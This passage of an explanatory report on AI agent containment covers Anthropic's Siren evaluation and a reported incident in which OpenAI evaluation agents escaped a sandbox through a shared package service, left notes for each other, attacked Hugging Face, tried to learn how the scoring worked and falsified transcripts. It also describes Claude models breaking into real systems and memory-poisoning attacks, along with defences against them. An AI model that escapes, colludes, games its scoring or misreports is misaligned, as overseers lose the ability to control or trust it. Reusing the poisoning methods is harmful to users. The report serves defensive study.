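The wording of the tasks may explain some of the excursions. Anthropic reran scenarios with parts of the tempting text removed, and HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases about searching widely, or about permissions, may have led the models to go out of bounds. An agent told to look everywhere is not clearly disobeying when it opens a folder it shouldn't. The company that owns the invoice assistant would still object if the folder held payroll data, even if the assistant did nothing with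 it.

Anthropic can't fully explain why the recent models did so much better. It attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result. It warns that the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use, because the scenarios were chosen to provoke it.

### Models that suspect a test

The models often considered in their reasoning whether the scenario was a test. The four recent models did so in 43 to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 at 67%, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The models with the least misuse were also the most suspicious. Anthropic says it can't tell whether they behaved well because they expected to be watched, or whether the same training made them both more cautious and more suspicious.

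Suspicion could also push the rates in the other direction. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of the two researchers behind Siren, said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude sometimes kept to restrictions better when it thought the situation was real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026). A model that believes its environment is simulated has less reason to obey them, and this belief played a part in one of the real incidents described later in this section. Siren's rates could therefore be too low or too high to reflect behaviour outside a test.

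### Rules, a reporting tool and a command filter

Anthropic tried several ways of keeping the models inside the sandbox. The easiest was to describe the sandbox in the model's standing instructions and add six rules. Among other things, the rules forbade the model to read the host's files outside its workspace, use credentials unrelated to the task or send data to unapproved destinations. If the task needed access that the model didn't have, the model was to stop and report the problem.

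These instructions cut excursions by 68 to 96%, depending on the model. With them, the recent models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter, which implies a rate of at least three quarters without the rules. The rules evidently depend on the model's willingness to follow them, and they helped least with the model that went outside most often. The temptation in these scenarios also comes from the model's own task, so the results don't show whether the rules would hold against a hostile email containing instructions to ignore them.

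Anthropic also gave the model a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who run the sandbox, which reduced excursions by 7 to 33 percentage points. When it added a second tool that showed whether another model had already reported the flaw, the recent models went outside the sandbox in 1.1 to 10% of scenarios. When an obstacle stops a model from finishing its task, a reporting tool gives it an alternative to failing or finding its own way round the obstacle.

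Anthropic also used the scenarios to calibrate Claude Code's auto mode, a filter that checks each command before it runs, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Siren suits this purpose because it produces realistic commands that are known to cross a boundary. Unlike a written rule, a filter can block a command even when the model tries to break out, but only if it classifies the command as harmful.

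### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious containment failure so far began inside OpenAI's research environment and ended in July 2026 with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which evaluates whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that its public products use so it could measure what the models could do without them.

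Each agent worked in its own container. Many tasks require extra software, so the agents could install packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally to keep containers from contacting public sites directly. All the agents used the same credential. The service therefore gave them a route towards the internet and a place to leave traces for each other.

The trouble started two months earlier in training runs, when an agent received a task on 8 May that depended on online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory but failed. A few days later another agent left a file there asking whether anyone could upload the data it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An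 internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

In late June, agents running ExploitGym exploited a different, previously unknown flaw and gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

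A day later the agents were exploiting another unknown flaw in the same service. On 9 July two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so it got out through Artifactory instead. Over the following days, agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used these along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production machines and download four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its side until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

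OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had tasks that errors in the benchmark made impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the secret string that counted as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked.

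It is hard to call the incident a misunderstanding, because the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.

The investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

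### An open connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

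The cause was a misconfiguration. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access and should break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data, but they set no limit on where it could look. Claude didn't need to break out of anything, and it got into the organisations' systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

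The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it came to recognise that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
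- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had false information about where it was. That fairly describes how the attacks began, but it fits the later stages less well. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising where it really was, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. The newest model behaved best, but three unplanned incidents with different tasks can't establish a trend.

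Anthropic later ran a much wider search, which included training environments, and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. By then the total was four incidents, all involving the same evaluation partner and the same kind of misconfiguration, and the search found no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now calls for a hardened sandbox by default in every cyber evaluation. It explains that these evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that companies run them many thousands of times.

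### Permissions that were too broad

Some failures involve no gap in the sandbox, as when the invoice assistant pays the wrong account through its own payment tool. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes an agent that handled a gym's reservations. The agent's permissions specified which part of the booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI therefore treats authorisation as a separate control that is as important as containment. It wants every action tied to a particular person, resource and condition, and an agent that delegates work to pass on no more authority than it has.

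### Would proper configuration have been enough?

Several security specialists attribute the Hugging Face incident to a badly built sandbox. The chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that it "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". Working from public disclosures, he scores OpenAI's environment on the *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* and gives its network boundary 2 out of 4 and its handling of credentials 0 or 1. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), says that an openly available model from 2025 could have done something similar with suitable software around it, and that people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, argues that long-established fundamentals still decide the outcome. Coder and Sophos both have a commercial interest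 in that conclusion.

The details of the incident give this side considerable support, because none of the failings required a highly capable opponent. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared one service and one credential. Staff saw warning signs in May and June but let the work continue. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI rebuilt the crashed service in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

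The argument against relying on configuration is that agents will keep finding unknown flaws. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents exploited at least three separate flaws in the same service, and repairing one did not stop them from finding the next. Darya Kaviani, Siren's other researcher, expects models to keep improving at this, so the question will increasingly be whether they resist temptation. In September, after OpenAI had published its plans for tighter controls, an agent used DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to contact an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model.

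Green also raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve. In the passage Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal agents similarly share email, chat and documents. He argues that these conditions are what a worm needs to spread from agent to agent, as the self-copying instructions did on OpenClaw. The agents would not have to leave their sandboxes, since the messages travel through channels that the sandboxes allow.

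Correct configuration would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because closing one connection was enough. Whether it would have prevented OpenAI's depends on what counts as configuration. Keeping the package service and patching it did not work. Removing it probably would have, at least against the route the agents took, because the network controls had refused the one direct connection that an agent tried from the virtual machine. OpenAI could perhaps have installed the necessary packages before each run and then cut the connection, but some of its workloads needed to browse the web or fetch packages during the run. For those workloads, the choice is between a less useful agent and a permitted service that may contain an unknown flaw.

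Even a sandbox with no network connection relies on its virtual machine to contain the agent. If the agent can break out to the host, as Schneier's tester found it could with an ordinary virtual machine, it may be able to use the host's connection. None of the incidents involved a stripped-down virtual machine on an offline host, so the sceptics have shown that permitted services fail against capable models, but not that every sandbox does.

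Even better-behaved models need sandboxes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July evaluation. The lowest rate in Siren was 0.6%, and if 10,000 agents misused something outside the sandbox at that rate, about 60 of them would do so. This is only an illustration, because Siren's rates don't predict real behaviour. But a single agent can be enough if it can tell the others what it found.

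A company with an invoice assistant is in an easier position than a lab that tests hacking skills. Its agent has no reason to look for security flaws, and the model's ordinary safeguards are switched on. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have identified the July activity as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did. The company can run the assistant's spreadsheet converter offline, but the mailbox has to stay connected because the assistant must read what outsiders send.

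## How is an agent's memory poisoned, and what does isolating it achieve?

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries in an agent's memory to change what it does later. The invoice assistant has to keep reading outsiders' email, and if it has persistent memory, some of what it reads will remain after the session ends. A sandbox does not prevent this, because the assistant has to be able to write to its own memory.

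### From an email to a payment a month later

Suppose an outsider posing as one of the company's suppliers emails the company this week and mentions that the supplier has changed banks. The email doesn't ask for a payment, and the supplier's next invoice won't arrive until next month.

In the first stage, the agent writes an entry to its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four ways this can happen. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, even one in an email. It may follow a standing policy from its developer, such as one to save relevant information. It may condense a whole session into a few notes when the session ends or the context grows too long. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The outsider's email can enter memory even without an instruction to remember it, because a supplier's new bank account is plainly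 relevant to an assistant that pays invoices.

The software then stores the note, often with tags or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) so that it can find the note later. Over the following weeks, the assistant may merge and shorten its notes. "Someone claiming to be the supplier emailed a new account number" can become "The supplier's account number has changed", which no longer shows that the claim came from an unverified email.

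The next month, an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier. The software retrieves the memory entries that most resemble the request and adds them to the context. The assistant reads the false account number and puts it into the payment call.

A check that covers only one session can miss this attack, both when the memory entry is planted and when it is used. This week's session contains a false email, but the assistant's only action is to write a routine note. Next month's session contains a harmful payment, but every email in it is genuine and the account number comes from the assistant's own memory. Benchmarks that start each task afresh miss the attack for the same reason. Waiting also does little to weaken the attack. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) put up to eight unrelated sessions between planting an entry and using it, and attacks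 on undefended agents still succeeded in 51 to 61% of runs.

### Poisoning and leakage between users

Memory can also cause harm when every entry in it is true. If a finance department shares one assistant, a note from the payroll manager's session might appear in an answer to a colleague who isn't allowed to see salaries. This leakage between users differs from poisoning, which corrupts the memory itself and can harm someone even if they are the assistant's only user.

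A shared memory store exposes its users to both problems. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's team agent for Slack, which serves everyone in a channel and builds a shared memory of the channel. Anyone who can post there may influence what the agent later tells the others.

Giving each user a separate store prevents leakage between users, as long as the software searches only the current user's entries. Separate stores do much less against poisoning, because the outsider's email enters the memory through the employee's own session.

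### What the attacker can reach

Early research assumed the attacker had a great deal of access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker writes entries directly to the memory store, and the agent retrieves them whenever a later request contains a chosen trigger phrase. Someone who can do this to the invoice assistant has already broken into the company's systems, so the attack is weak evidence about the risk from an ordinary email.

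MINJA, a 2025 attack, requires only the access of an ordinary user. The attacker asks questions worded so that the agent writes a misleading record to its memory, which it later retrieves for another user. The attack works only if users share a memory. The MINJA paper reports that records were planted in over 95% of attempts, and that the attack then succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets.

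Those results came mostly from agents with little else in their memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, trying to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent had six legitimate entries in memory before the attack, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

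The agent retrieved only the three entries most similar to each question, so genuine entries could crowd out the planted ones. When it retrieved ten, the attack's success rates rose again to 38% and 27%. The study is small, with one pair of patients and one target question, and its agent measured similarity by counting the letters that differ. It still suggests that attacks will work best on subjects the memory holds little about, such as a supplier the company has just started using.

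Many newer systems also extract facts from a conversation and rewrite them before storage, which disrupts the older attacks. Wang and colleagues tested this with personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 legitimate memory entries. The table shows how often an agent gave the attacker's answer to a question containing the trigger, as a range across the agents and memory systems.

| Attack | Text stored as written | Text extracted and rewritten first |
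|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43 to 72% | 0 to 31% |
| MINJA | 6 to 45% | 1 to 26% |
| MemPoison | 92 to 99% | 77 to 95% |

Rewriting often dropped AgentPoison's trigger, changed its wording or stored it separately from the harmful content. MemPoison, the team's own attack, survives rewriting because it presents the trigger and the harmful content as a single coherent fact, which the extraction step tends to keep. Rewriting can therefore remove poisoned entries that weren't designed to survive it, but it offers little protection against an attacker who expects it.

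### Poisoning through email and other content

The invoice case requires even less access than MINJA, because the outsider never talks to the assistant and only sends it something to read. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested this kind of attack with 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes.

| Agent | Harmful entry reached memory | Stored entry affected a later session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% |
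| Hermes | 67% | 65% |

The second rate covers only the entries that reached memory. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, like the supplier's new account. Hermes stored 64.5% of these and OpenClaw 8.3%.

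Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found much higher rates with GhostWriter, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. In one example, which closely resembles the invoice case, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and weeks later the agent sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the harmful content reached memory in about 98% of trials, and agents acted on it about 60% of the time on average.

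Most of these memory systems save nearly everything they receive, which explains why they stored so many of the attacker's claims. Each memory already held the emails, meetings and deadlines of a simulated working week, so a few genuine entries may protect an agent less when the attacker's claim looks like an update to them. Agents acted on the attacker's claims least often (28 to 63%, depending on the model) with the system that stores past action plans as examples instead of storing facts.

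Storing a malicious entry and acting on it are separate failures, and a model can seem safe only because the test never prompted it to act. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) showed this with a document disguised as a company rule about forwarding email. GPT-5.4 stored the rule in all 40 runs but sent nothing to the attacker when the user asked for a draft. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, the attacker received a copy in all 20 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the attacker received nothing in the 40 draft runs and a copy in 6 of the 20 send runs.

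Of the 29 hosted models Leong tested in October 2026, 18 emailed the attacker at least once, and seven did so in nine or more of ten runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the forwarding rule. The set-up made it easier for the attacker to get the rule into memory, because the user had asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them.

### Separate stores and limits on writing

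Giving each user a separate memory store stops MINJA, an attack that depends on one user's records reaching another. As Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop an attack through a web page or an email, because the victim's own agent reads the text and writes the entry into the victim's store.

A company can also separate memory by task. If the assistant kept one store for sorting mail and another for making payments, the false note would not be available for payments next month. IsolateGPT separates apps in a similar way. But genuine changes of bank details also arrive by email, and the assistant needs them to make payments. If the company lets the assistant copy such details into the payment store, it can copy false ones too.

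The company could also restrict who may write to memory by instructing the assistant to save only what the employee asks it to save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends narrow policies of this kind, and the difference between OpenClaw and Hermes supports the advice. But it is difficult to establish what the employee has asked for. In one type of attack in the study, the hostile text is designed to make the assistant treat the user's agreement to something in ordinary conversation as permission to save. The harmful entry reached memory in 68% of these cases on OpenClaw, its worst result, and in 76% on Hermes. Requiring the user to approve each entry helps only if the software shows the user the entry and ties the approval to it.

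### Screening entries

Detectors built for prompt injection look for instructions, so they can miss a false fact that contains none. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with obvious warning signs but only 42.5% of those without. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap when they used PromptArmor's method with a ChatGPT model. This setup flagged 85% of their emails that gave instructions but only 6% of those that politely described a false fact.

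Their own defence, AM-Sentry, checks what an entry could do and who supplied it. In its strictest version, a model scores each candidate entry on seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories, and how far to trust its source. The user is trusted most and unknown outsiders least. Ordinary code rejects any entry that scores too badly. A second model then looks for signs that the text manipulated the first one. An optional screen repeats part of the check when the agent retrieves an entry.

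With three of the four models, the strictest version cut the share of harmful entries reaching memory to an average of 15%. With the fourth, a small Llama model, 77% still got in. Adding the retrieval screen brought the success rate of the whole attack below 12% on the three stronger models and to about 20% on Llama. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. The twelve defences that adaptive attackers broke had also done well before anyone designed attacks for them, so AM-Sentry would probably do no better than these figures.

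A model asked to score how much it trusts each memory entry can reject too many or accept too many, as Sunil and colleagues found with their own scoring system. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a perfect trust score, so checking the scores again at retrieval would not have removed any of them.

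### Looking for agreement between entries

A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, compares the memory entries an agent retrieves and treats any entry that differs from the rest as an anomaly. Torres and colleagues argue that this suits memories of how the agent solved earlier tasks, because similar tasks lead to comparable reasoning. They think it cannot be applied to a store of separate facts, which contains no such reasoning to compare.

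The invoice assistant's notes are mostly facts. Its older entries would contradict the false account number, but they would equally contradict a genuine new one. An attacker can also create false agreement by sending the same claim from several addresses. In Louck's tests, repeated planted entries defeated a rule that accepted a value if two entries agreed on it or a supporting entry looked harmless.

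### Removing the recall tool

The most drastic defence stops the agent from reading its stored memory. Leong tested this by removing the tool that returns the content of a stored entry. The agent could still save entries and see a list of their names.

The main experiment used nine open models, chosen because they had proved vulnerable, with 40 runs for each model and defence. Each attack ran over four sessions. The agent found the false forwarding rule in a document collection and saved it, did two unrelated tasks, and then wrote an email. Filters on the user's input failed because the rule arrived in a document. Small classifiers scanned the document but did not flag it. Adding four security rules to the agent's instructions did not protect any model whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce. Removing recall reduced attack success to 0% on eight of the nine models.

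The ninth model, QwQ-32B, did the opposite. It never sent the email when it could recall the rule, and sent it in all 40 runs when it couldn't. The result did not recur after a restart, so Leong treats it only as an illustration. But it revealed a way round the defence, because the model, unable to read its memory, had found the original rule again by searching the document collection. Three models from other providers did the same in a separate test, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% of runs on GLM-5, 55% on gpt-oss-120b and 97.5% on Mistral Large 3. When Leong also removed the document search, no attack succeeded in 905 runs on two OpenAI models.

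This route was unusually easy to find because the collection held only three documents, two of them malicious. But the invoice assistant would have a similar route. If the outsider's email is still in the mailbox next month, an assistant without recall may find it when searching for the supplier's bank details.

Leong also tried a milder version on three models. This version keeps the recall tool but removes any email address the user has not mentioned in the current message, along with instructions about where to send mail. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%. An attacker could get past the filter by disguising the address.

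### How an untrusted origin disappears

The false note is dangerous because it no longer looks like an outsider wrote it. A system that records where each note came from should prevent this, but Louck argues that the record itself can go wrong in three ways, which the paper calls laundering.

- The agent summarises the outsider's text. The new note is in the agent's own words, and its link to the email may be lost.
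- A trusted tool repeats the text. If the assistant copies the account number into a company spreadsheet and reads it back, the number now comes from the company's own software.
- Several untrusted sources repeat the claim, and the system mistakes the repetition for confirmation.

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, ties an entry's authority to its origin, and none of these steps can change that link. When the agent writes an entry, a monitor outside the model labels it based only on the channel the content came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, but untrusted content can't.

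The label also passes to anything the agent derives from the entry, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. The monitor has no access to what happens inside a tool, so it marks the tool's output as untrusted whenever any of the inputs were. This closes the route through the spreadsheet, but it sometimes marks a result as untrusted when the outsider's text did not affect it. Information-flow control applies similar rules within one task, and TMA-NM extends them across sessions.

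When the assistant proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, the monitor picks out the detail that matters for security, here the account number. It then follows these steps:

1. If no untrusted entry supplied the number, it allows the payment.
2. If one did, it looks for at least two independent trusted sources that confirm the number, such as the company's supplier register and the bank. If it finds them, it allows the payment.
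3. If it doesn't, it asks the user. An approval covers one payment, of one amount, to one account, and works only once.
4. Without an approval, it refuses.

The monitor also keeps a log of its decisions in which any later alteration would show.

### The separation theorem

Louck states the argument formally. A defence *D* gives each memory entry *x* a level of authority: untrusted, agent or trusted, in rising order. Let *τ* be any sequence of laundering steps. The defence is malleable if some entry and some sequence exist for which

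*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*),

which means that laundering has raised the entry's authority although nobody entitled to do so agreed. If this can never happen, the defence is non-malleable.

The theorem separates the two kinds of defence in three parts. First, any defence that relies on an entry's content, or on a record of its sources that laundering can alter, will in some case let an untrusted entry cause a consequential action. Second, the same is true of any defence that doesn't fix an entry's label when the entry is written. Third, a defence will never let this happen if it fixes the label at that point and raises the entry's authority only through two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval.

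A program checked these claims by examining every state that a small model of the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. For the third claim, the program examined 3,270 states. Louck then argues that the third claim extends to memories of any size because no single step can break the security property. The program verified this for each step in the small model, but Louck argued by hand that size makes no difference.

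The result depends heavily on the model's definition of laundering, in which a paraphrase can change an entry's content and the record of its sources, but never its origin label. It follows almost directly that a defence that uses only the content and the record will fail, while one that uses the label will hold. The theorem helps identify what a system must protect, but it can't show that real software will assign the labels correctly.

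### What the tests of TMA-NM measured

Louck compared TMA-NM with three earlier types of defence on eight models. Direct attacks left the untrusted entry in its original form, while laundered attacks used the three methods above. The last column shows how often each defence allowed legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
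|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of each entry's sources | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control for one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM blocked all 192 attacks of each kind, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 2%. It also blocked all 1,152 attempts using four poisoning attacks published by other researchers, which succeeded 38% of the time against undefended agents. On Mem0, a commercially used memory system, it reduced attack success from 50% to zero, even though Mem0 rewrites the entries it stores.

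The comparison with earlier defences is less informative. Two of the three made no difference against laundering, since 68% is also the rate with no defence. Louck wrote the rules that stand in for the earlier defences, and those rules largely determine the outcome. The rule for information-flow control treats everything in memory as clean, so it can't stop an attack that comes from memory. This matches the systems it represents, which are designed to protect a single session, but it doesn't show how they would perform if somebody adapted them.

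Louck also tested stronger versions of the earlier approaches. When a model scored the content of each entry, the best setting that still allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of laundered attacks, well below 68%. A stricter system of source records blocked every action whose record was inconclusive, including legitimate ones. It stopped every attack that relied on summarising but let through 74% of those that used a trusted tool.

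### Where TMA-NM could fail

The guarantee holds only if the labels are right. The monitor treats anything that arrives through the user's channel as trusted, so if the employee pastes the outsider's account number into a message to the assistant, the monitor will accept it as the employee's own. People do pass on outsiders' text this way. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee gave Claude Code a prompt from an email.

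The confirming sources must also be independent. In a test on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while one who controlled two succeeded 67% of the time. Two sources that depend on the same data should count as one. TMA-NM stopped attacks through such a pair because it had a record of the connection, but a company may not know about every connection. For example, if its supplier register and accounting software both take bank details from the same form, one false form could supply both confirmations.

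The monitor must also identify which entry an account number came from. In the main comparison, the test software already had this information. Some other experiments traced the number by matching text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value. A model might also assemble the number from several harmless-looking fragments. TMA-NM controls only actions, so the assistant can still repeat the false number in an answer, and the employee might then make the payment by hand.

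All of this evidence comes from one author, Louck, who designed the defence, the benchmark and the stand-ins for competing defences. An independent replication would be stronger evidence, especially if it ran the original software of the earlier systems. Louck has published the code, the test data and the formal model, so other researchers can attempt a replication.

### How much useful memory each defence leaves

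An agent that saves and recalls information freely should become more helpful over time, but doing so also made Hermes easier to poison than OpenClaw. The study didn't measure how much more useful Hermes's memory was, so it doesn't show whether the extra risk came with any benefit.

Torres and colleagues did measure utility, by asking agents about the simulated working week, including details that had changed during it, and giving them tasks that depended on the answers. For the memory system they report in full, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small Llama model lost more because it rejected many legitimate entries. The typical loss is small, but five days of invented office work may not include many of the unusual but genuine messages that a strict policy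 would reject.

Leong's experiment can't show how much removing recall harms performance, because its ordinary tasks didn't need recall. Under attack, one model stopped work in the final session when it found the recall tool missing, and never attempted the email. Removing recall probably harms performance a lot on tasks that depend on memory, since memory roughly quadrupled the number of successful runs in Singh's test of programming agents.

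TMA-NM's utility depends on a rule that lets trusted sources confirm an untrusted value. In a wider set of tests, agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks both with and without TMA-NM. When Louck removed this rule, attacks still failed, but the completion rate fell from 96% to 77%. If no trusted source confirms the value, TMA-NM must ask the user before acting, and Louck did not measure how often that would happen in practice.

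The invoice assistant would have to ask for confirmation whenever a supplier really did change banks, since the news usually arrives first in an unconfirmed email. A company that already phones suppliers to check new bank details would lose very little time. An agent that buys from sellers it has read about online would have to ask far more often, because few of those sellers' details would appear in two trusted sources.

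## Can a plan be shielded from the data the agent reads?

TMA-NM checks a payment after the assistant has read the outsider's text and decided to act. Other defences fix the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. If the employee's request alone determines the plan, an email the assistant opens later can't add a step to it.

### Choosing the steps first

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security with current models. They describe narrower designs in which untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action after the agent reads it.

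In the plan-then-execute design, a model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls, and the software refuses any call that isn't on the list. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan contains one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't make the agent delete files or look up passwords, because those calls aren't in the plan. It can still change the text of the email, because the agent writes that text after reading the calendar.

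In the two-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text, and its answers are stored in named variables. The privileged model refers to the variables by name without receiving their contents. If the plan is to send a message to an address found in a document, ordinary software fills in the address just before sending.

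These designs stop an attacker from adding actions that the user's request didn't call for, such as an extra payment. The attacker can still corrupt the details of an action the user did want, such as the account number in a genuine payment, by fooling the quarantined model, because the software passes on whatever that model returns.

### The invoice task in CaMeL

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), combines the two-model pattern with rules about data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL's parts work together. Suppose the employee asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's invoice from one named supplier.

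1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the supplier's email, has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, makes one payment and reports the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
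3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format. The interpreter gives both values the email's label, because they derive from it.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs the policy for the payment tool. The policy is a small function that examines the call, its details and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

If the email contains an order to make a second payment, no second payment is made even if the quarantined model follows the order, because that model has no payment tool and the program contains only one payment. But the quarantined model can still return the outsider's account number instead of the supplier's. Without a suitable policy, the program will then run as written and send its one payment to the outsider. A forged invoice with no instructions in it would have the same effect.

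Only a rule about data can stop this. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The rule would stop the outsider, but it would also block genuine invoice payments, because the recipient and amount normally arrive by email.

The company could instead have the program take the account number from the supplier records and only the amount from the email. The policy would then require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted amount up to some limit. As long as outside text can't change the supplier records, an outsider could not redirect the payment, although a forged invoice could still inflate it.

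### CaMeL's results and cost

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but even with no attack present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%. This early figure is hard to check because the paper's citation for CaMeL leads to a different paper. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) goes further, describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's.

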